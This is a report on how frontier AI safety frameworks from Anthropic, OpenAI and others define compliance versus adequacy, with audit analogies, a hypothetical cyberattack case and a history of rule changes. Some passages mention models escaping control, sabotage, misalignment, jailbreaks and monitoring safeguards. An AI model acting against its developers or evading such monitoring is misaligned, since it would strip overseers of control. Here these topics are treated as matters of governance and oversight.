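# Compliance and adequacy in AI companies' safety frameworks

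## Safety frameworks and the two questions to ask after harm

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from those models at an acceptable level. These risks include help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two well-known examples. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

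When a model contributes to a serious harm, there are two questions to ask about its developer's safety framework, and a yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether the company did what the framework required. The second is whether doing so would have kept the risk acceptable.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, each describing a level of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

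A company tests a model to learn what it can do, so the test has to draw out the model's full capabilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score low on a weapons test even though it has the relevant knowledge, and a user who gets around the refusals could obtain that knowledge. Testers therefore often use a version that seldom refuses and connect it to the software tools a real attacker would have.

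A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Some, such as access restrictions, monitoring, and filters that block dangerous requests, limit what users can do with it. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Nine of the twelve frameworks also include conditions for holding back a release when the safeguards are not ready, and eight include conditions for halting development.

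Companies differ considerably in who judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, while Microsoft leaves it to executive officers or their delegates, and Naver to the board or its risk committee. All twelve frameworks also include provisions for amending them. Microsoft commits to discussing improvements every six months, and Google DeepMind commits to updating its framework at least once a year. Anyone investigating a harm therefore has to establish which version was in force when the company made the relevant decision.

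Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, the year METR introduced the idea. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the principle as "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Legislators then began to make the voluntary practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and a Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act contains similar commitments for companies that sign it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025; Andrews, writing for the privacy association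 IAPP, reported that it covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to mandate independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

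### Compliance and adequacy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines the company's risk management practices and justifies how those practices keep risk acceptable. Compliance and adequacy can each fail without the other. Compliance means that the company carried out the practices it described. Adequacy means that the justification holds, so the practices would keep risk at an acceptable level if followed.

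Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, base their proposal for outside reviewers on this distinction. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are good enough for the risks. Because adequacy also covers implementation, the two overlap slightly. A company could run a required test in a lazy way that the framework's text permits, and so pass the compliance review but fail the adequacy review.

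The new laws focus more on compliance than adequacy. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer sets its own thresholds but must describe how it defines them. The yearly auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework section, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls. The report need not assess whether the thresholds are set at the right level, so a company with a weak framework could receive a clean report. One argument for this approach is John Bailey's in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. The EU's Code, which uses the word "adherence" for compliance, gives more weight to adequacy.

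### The same distinction in auditing

Financial auditors have worked with this separation for years. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201*, which dates from 2007, governs audits of internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that prevent or catch errors and fraud in a company's accounts, such as a second signature on large payments.

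The auditor tests each selected control in two ways. To test design effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control does operate as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it worked as designed. If the design is sound but the control works differently in practice, or the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence, the auditor records a deficiency in operation.

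The PCAOB also separates the quality of a control from the outcome. Auditors rate the severity of a deficiency by whether the controls could reasonably be expected to miss a misstatement at some point and how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one has occurred. They also may not infer that a control works from the absence of detected errors.

Technology companies face the same two tests in SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on firms such as cloud providers that handle other companies' data. A Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at a single point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, which the audit firm Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at six to eighteen months. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) says the auditor's opinion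 in a Type 2 report addresses both design and operating effectiveness, and the Journal of Accountancy gave a similar description in 2011. By this measure, a framework on a company's website is weaker evidence than even a Type 1 report, because publication alone involves no independent opinion on the design.

Compliance corresponds closely to operating effectiveness, but adequacy corresponds less closely to design effectiveness. A financial auditor judges whether controls are designed to meet a specific target, preventing material misstatements or detecting them in time, and uses a recognised control framework that other companies also use. An AI company's target is "acceptable" risk, and the company largely decides for itself what that means.

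### Five possible findings

After a harm, an investigation that asks both questions can arrive at any of five findings:

1. The company broke a rule in its framework.
2. The company followed the rules, but they were too weak.
3. No rule covered the event.
4. The rule was too vague for anyone to say whether the company followed it.
5. The company followed sound rules, and a residual risk, one that it had knowingly accepted, came about.

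An invented case shows how they differ. A company's framework sets a threshold for cyberattack capability. Before releasing a new model, staff must remove its refusals, give it hacking tools and run it through 40 simulated break-ins. A model that completes 20 or more is over the threshold, and the company may offer it only to vetted customers under close monitoring. The new model completes 14, a safety committee signs off, and the company puts the model on general sale with ordinary safeguards. Four months later, a small criminal group uses it to break into a hospital chain's network, and the chain has to cancel operations for a week. All five findings fit what the public knows, which is that the model tested below the threshold, the company released it, and criminals then used it in an attack.

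**A broken rule.** Suppose the testing team was short of time and ran the exercises on the ordinary version of the model, with its refusals intact. Investigators would find the evidence in test logs, configuration files and the papers given to the committee. Staff interviews would help less, because the PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest form of evidence about a control and re-performance as the strongest. So the investigators should rerun the test as the framework required. If the model now completes 26 break-ins, the breach allowed its release, and the remedy is enforcement, which means restricting the model, holding the responsible managers to account, and blocking future releases until someone has checked the test set-up. If it completes 15, the company still broke its rule, but the model would have gone on sale anyway, and something else explains the attack.

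Real allegations of this kind are hard to settle from outside because the company holds the records. After an incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model working against its developers' intentions.

**Rules that were too weak.** Suppose the team ran the test exactly as written, and 14 was the true score. It is clear from the attackers' chat logs that they never needed the model to complete a break-in alone, because they did the steps it was bad at and used it for the ones they could not manage. The test measured only what the model could do by itself. The evidence for this finding is the mismatch between what was tested and how the harm happened, together with whatever the company could have known beforehand,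 such as warnings from its own staff or results at other companies. The remedy is to rewrite the framework by lowering the pass mark, adding exercises with a human partner, or extending the monitoring to models below the threshold. Disciplining the testers would achieve nothing, since they followed the rules. A rule can also be both too weak and broken. If the team had used the wrong version of a test that would have missed the danger anyway, fixing the procedure alone would leave the hospital as exposed as before.

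**No rule.** In another version of the story, the test was good and the score was right for the model at the time. Two months after release, the company added a feature that lets many copies of the model work together for days, but its framework required tests only for new models. Investigators would find this gap by comparing the chain of events with the framework, step by step, until they reached a step that no clause covered and nobody was responsible for. The company then needs a new rule with a named owner, and it should search for similar gaps.

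An auditor would file this under deficiencies in design, along with the weak test. Separating the two is useful because a weak rule needs repair, whereas a missing rule suggests that the company's understanding of the risk was incomplete. The distinction is not sharp, since one could also call the missing retest a weakness in the testing rule. Real companies' frameworks also cover different risks, so an event that breaches one company's rules could fall outside another's. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's extends to harmful manipulation and to misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

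**A rule too vague to apply.** Suppose instead that the framework did require a new test after any "significant" update, and the company ran none when it added the feature. Whether that was a breach depends on what "significant" means. If several competent readers study the same record and disagree, that is strong evidence that the rule is too vague. Internal guidance from before the release might settle the meaning, and reviewers could then say whether the company broke the rule. An interpretation that the company first offers after the attack should count for much less. Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers will sometimes have to report that they cannot determine compliance, and they warn that reviews of very vague commitments may become box-ticking. They recommend replacing optional clauses with stated conditions that trigger a stated action.

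OpenAI has already had a dispute of this type. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI rejected the group's reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

Even a clearly worded threshold can be hard to apply, because the measurement can be unclear. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has plainly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has crossed it. The framework therefore needs a default for uncertain cases, and Anthropic's practice was to apply the stricter safeguards.

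**Accepted residual risk.** Finally, suppose that the company followed every rule and had foreseen roughly this event. Before the release, it documented its estimate of how often a model at this level would help a capable group of criminals, why that risk was acceptable, and who accepted it. Investigators redo the reasoning with the information available at the time and find it sound. The hospital may still have a claim to compensation, but the framework can stay as it is while the company checks the rate of such events against its estimate. If the company expected one attack in ten years and sees three in the first, the estimate was probably too low and the rules too weak.

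Auditors accept findings like this one because effective control, in the PCAOB's terms, gives reasonable but not absolute assurance, and a control can count as effective despite some deviations. But a company has an interest in this finding, since it is the only one of the five that clears both its conduct and its framework. The finding ought therefore to carry the heaviest burden of proof. A statement written after the attack that the company had always accepted the risk proves very little. Even with good records, investigators could reach this finding only by concluding that the framework was adequate, and Anthropic itself concedes that the science of testing models is not yet developed enough to give conclusive answers about what they can do.

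## How companies define compliance with their own frameworks

Before investigators can find that a company broke its safety framework, they have to work out which of the framework's sentences are rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines firm commitments with recommendations for the whole industry and goals that the company may miss. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is simpler in form, but its main requirement depends on a judgement by OpenAI's own leaders. At both companies, a procedural breach, such as a late report or a missing approval, would be much easier to prove than a breach of a rule about how safe the models must be.

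### What binds Anthropic

Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has one column for its own plans and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. One row covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. In the industry column, it asks developers for "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too but does not guarantee it, and says of the industry recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A release that fell short of those recommendations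 would therefore not breach the policy.

Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to safeguards that would bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Releasing a model without those safeguards would have breached the old policy, but an investigator applying the new one would have to treat it mainly as a question of adequacy.

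The goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company said it had moderate confidence of succeeding. In October it marked the goal as completed, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Missing the deadline would not have been a breach, but not disclosing the miss would have been, because Anthropic commits to discussing missed goals in its Risk Reports.

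The core of Anthropic's firm commitments is to publish one of those reports every three to six months. Each must set out the evidence on its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Compliance covers whether Anthropic publishes that argument on time, but not whether the argument is right, which is a question of adequacy.

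Some deadlines are less strict than they appear. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow determination delays publication without breaching the requirement.

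Anthropic commits less firmly to maintaining its safeguards than to reporting on them. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. If the company switched off a monitoring system in March and disclosed this in June, it could have complied throughout. The policy also requires Anthropic to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk, but the company can meet this requirement even if the attempt fails.

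The only clauses that require Anthropic to delay a model are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed. The delay can end once Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must match their overall standard of safety, again delaying if necessary.

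These are real commitments to stop, but they are hard to enforce because an investigator would need to know what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

### Who decides at Anthropic and who hears of a breach

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

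The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report only if a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the reasoning that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Going ahead without both approvals would be one of the clearest possible breaches of the policy. However, Anthropic does not define "a major role", and it leaves judgement calls about the policy's meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, one of the two people whose authority the clause limits, may therefore also decide whether it applies.

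Anthropic employees who suspect a breach can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any confirmed breach, protecting the person who reported it, and updating the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The board must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic says only that it "may provide public notice".

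Anthropic sets out the details in a separate noncompliance policy. In March 2026 it posted an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, which has analysed the policy from a whistleblower's point of view, points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public. The reporting channels are also of little use to an employee who thinks the company is following its rules but the rules are too weak, though that person could still object when Anthropic collects internal feedback on a Risk Report.

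Anthropic provides for two kinds of outside review, which correspond fairly well to compliance and adequacy. For compliance, it commits to commissioning a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". Versions 2 and 3 of the policy both contain this commitment, and both say the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but would not have to assess whether its conclusions were sound. Anthropic does not list which commitments are the main ones, and the clause does not require it to publish the result.

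Version 3 adds an external review of the Risk Reports, in which outsiders examine the quality of the reasoning and say where they disagree. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve it, and reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange this review only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits too much from its public version for outside readers to judge its conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" such reviews.

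### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

There is already a small record of breaches. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and disclosed four cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous clause required.
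- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for between the scale of the tested model and the scale at which a model might become dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. The late tests are the easiest breach to prove and probably the least important, especially as Anthropic used the extra days to improve them. The techniques missing from the tests matter more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to be below a threshold. Anthropic believed that its tests had not substantially understated the models' abilities, but it based this on its own assessment.

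Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about the placeholder tasks, and stated in the policy that nobody could yet confidently predict the safety margin. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it began to track the gaps. There is a good case for each change, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one and a company cannot follow a rule that the science does not support. But a company that rewrites the rules it misses can improve its compliance without becoming any safer, and in 2024 only Anthropic could judge whether that was happening.

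### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

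The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on release and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

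The advisory group has little independent power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may reject its advice. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". So overruling or even bypassing the group is not clearly a breach.

OpenAI allows one explicit exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An outsider could easily check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but OpenAI makes the assessment of overall risk itself.

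Any OpenAI employee may report a possible violation of its framework. The company commits to tracking and appropriately investigating these reports and to taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it substantiates one. Unlike Anthropic, it does not commit in the framework to telling the board about confirmed breaches. It also does not promise a regular outside review of compliance. It will bring in outsiders to test a model or its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. Outside auditors regularly review OpenAI's security controls, but they do not check whether the company followed the rest of the framework.

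### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new document serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

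The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would cover an attack that killed 200 people, which is well below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

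The Frontier Governance Framework is the document a California regulator could most directly enforce, because state law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has named this document as that framework. In Europe, the fuller document behind the public summary would probably matter more. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, and breaking it is not automatically illegal. But OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices, and the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments. A regulator could argue that those parts of the Preparedness Framework are enforceable too.

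The division matters most for OpenAI's strictest rule, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the document a regulator would find harder to enforce. In it, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyberattack capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. The legal document describes the same capability in almost the same words, as Tier 3, but has no equivalent instruction to halt, only a general rule against deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

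Anthropic also separates its Responsible Scaling Policy from its legal duties. It calls the policy voluntary and addresses laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it | Same deployment process as the Preparedness Framework; directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee risk for EU purposes |
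| Example of a clear breach | No Risk Report for more than six months | Releasing a High model without assessing its safeguards | Releasing a covered model without documenting why its risks are acceptable |
| Who is told | Board, every quarter and promptly in serious cases; public notice is optional | No stated duty to tell the board or the public of a breach | Authorities, when an incident is legally reportable; no general duty to announce a breach |
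| Exceptions | Changes to described safeguards, if Anthropic reports them | Weaker safeguards after a rival's release, under stated conditions | No exception for rivals' releases |
| Outside check | Procedural review about once a year; review of Risk Reports in some cases | Testing and expert opinions at OpenAI's discretion; security audits | Expert input at OpenAI's discretion; security audits |

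### How the wording leaves room for judgement

OpenAI's central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Staff identify the ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure every safeguard and what score it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. It lists examples of suitable safeguards and tests but says they are not a definitive checklist.

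OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and so do not commit OpenAI to much. The critique is right about the missing level, but if OpenAI released a model with a safeguard that had missed the score OpenAI set for it, that would still be good evidence of a breach. Investigators would need internal records to show this, since OpenAI does not commit to publishing the scores.

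The legal document has a similar gap. In it, OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", but gives no general definition of either. OpenAI must, however, document why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail, which would give an investigator a record made before any harm occurred.

Anthropic argues for leaving such room because it found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Such judgments have been difficult for Anthropic itself. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating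 AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

Companies also announce standards that are not yet part of any framework. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. Until OpenAI codifies the requirement, a training run without such documentation does not breach it.

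OpenAI's model Astra shows how much can depend on wording. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter security controls, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, but it did not announce a halt to all development. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

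Whether OpenAI complied in August depends on how one reads the instruction to halt until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". On a strict reading, OpenAI had to define a Critical standard before work could continue, and a list of stricter controls is not clearly one. On a looser reading, OpenAI specified the controls by announcing them, so it had to stop only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI could also argue that the duty had not yet begun because it had not concluded that Astra was Critical. This defence is weakened by OpenAI's own legal document, in which it writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The public record does not settle whether OpenAI complied, and investigators would need to know whether the Safety Advisory Group had approved a written Critical standard by August 7 and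 what work on Astra continued before it did.

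## What triggers a review and how thresholds are changed

A company that finds one of its rules unclear or unworkable can rewrite it. Some rewriting is necessary, because a framework written for chatbots fits badly once models can work alone for days. But a company can also relax a rule just before it would have applied, and comply with the new version while offering less protection than it had promised. An investigator who reads only the version in force when the harm occurred would miss the change.

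### What obliges a company to look again

The frameworks contain four kinds of trigger: a fixed interval, a new model or a gain in capability, an incident or near miss, and information from outside the company. Most of them require the company to reassess a model, but few require it to reassess the framework, which it would need to do if a threshold were in the wrong place.

| Trigger | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
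|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Risk Report on its models every three to six months; no set interval for reviewing the policy | Decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models; assessment of the framework at least every 12 months |
| New model or capability gain | Analysis of the model when a significantly more capable one goes public, or within 30 days of determining that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | New risk assessment and updated model report if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds; no deadline in days |
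| Incident or near miss | No review of the policy; the next Risk Report covers noteworthy departures from the described safeguards | Possible update of the model report after a serious incident; no set deadline for reviewing the framework |
| Outside information | Significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, if the cost is similar | Changes in law, industry practice and incidents elsewhere feed into the framework assessment |

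Neither company clearly commits in these documents to reviewing its framework after one of its own models causes harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such clause. An employee's report of suspected noncompliance starts an investigation, but there is no breach to report if the company followed its rules and harm occurred anyway. The next Risk Report might discuss whether a decision to use a model internally looks reasonable in light of new information, but the report need not cover the threshold behind that decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy "as needed", which leaves the matter to the officer's judgement. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so this finding applies only to the Responsible Scaling Policy, not to everything that binds the company.

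OpenAI goes somewhat further in its legal framework. Its response teams must look for the root cause of an incident and take steps towards a longer-term solution, although a written retrospective is optional. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also reassess the model and update its report as appropriate if a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The yearly assessment of the framework must consider whether the framework is adequate, and OpenAI lists "other incidents affecting the industry" among the factors that its lawyers take into account. These factors could be either extra occasions for an assessment or topics for the yearly one. If they are only topics, OpenAI could wait ten months to assess the framework after a harm that happened two months after the last assessment.

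One advantage of fixed intervals over the other triggers is that nobody has to admit that something went wrong. Google DeepMind, for example, promises to update its framework at least once a year, and Microsoft discusses improvements every six months. An incident trigger depends on employees recognising an incident and reporting it. OpenAI was still building its system for this in September 2026, when it disclosed six more safety incidents and began to roll out a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

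Anthropic's 30-day limit is the only reassessment deadline in either document that is given in days, and it now covers fewer risks. In version 3.0, it applied to internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, it applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research, so a large jump in an internal model's biological capability no longer starts the 30 days by itself. One argument for this change is that the main biological threat comes from outside users, who cannot reach an internal model. Anthropic did not make that argument in its changelog, where it wrote only that version 3.3 "refines our approach" to such updates.

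In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of safeguards. Version 3 of its policy has no equivalent commitment. Anthropic has often revised the policy without being required to, including four amendments between April and July 2026.

### Who can change a rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It usually gives some reasons for the changes but does not promise to. It keeps the old versions on its website.

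The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the chief information security officer are among those who can propose changes to OpenAI's legal framework. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", but the document does not say that either must approve them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its justification for them within 30 days of the update.

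OpenAI thus promises more than Anthropic about explaining changes, but less about when it will disclose them. A new threshold could be in force for a month before anyone outside the company learned of it, and if harm occurred in that month, the public would be judging the company by the old version. Neither company commits to advance notice or a comment period, so outside critics usually respond to changes already made.

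### Rules changed shortly before they would have applied

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy required predefined sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models of increasing capability. The ASL-3 safeguards were aimed mainly at people with modest resources who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. They included a security standard that specified which kinds of attackers Anthropic had to be able to stop from stealing its model weights.

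On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to that standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, very skilled employees working for a foreign government). The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

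Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological threat it was worried about involved many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely to lead to that than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. For models that can automate AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

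This argument is reasonable about likelihood but less convincing about severity, because a company can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights. Anthropic also cited no new evidence about insiders, and it could have made the same argument a year earlier. The amendment changed little in practice if Anthropic's security in May 2025 already met the old standard. Otherwise, the amendment is what allowed Anthropic to comply when it activated ASL-3, and a compliance review under the new text would have found no violation.

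At about the same time, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. The promise was meant to ensure that it would not reach a new level without knowing how to recognise the next. Anthropic recorded the decision in its changelog for March 31, 2025, explaining that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Under the old promise, it would have needed tests for the fourth level by the time it had a model at the third, which it reached within two months. Anthropic replaced that promise with the one to reconsider all thresholds after an upgrade, which lasted eleven months.

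Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless it could keep the risk acceptable. It also dropped the later safety levels, which it had left largely undefined, and turned a security standard meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards it already had.

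Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research, set at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, but it had removed the rule that would soon have required a similar one.

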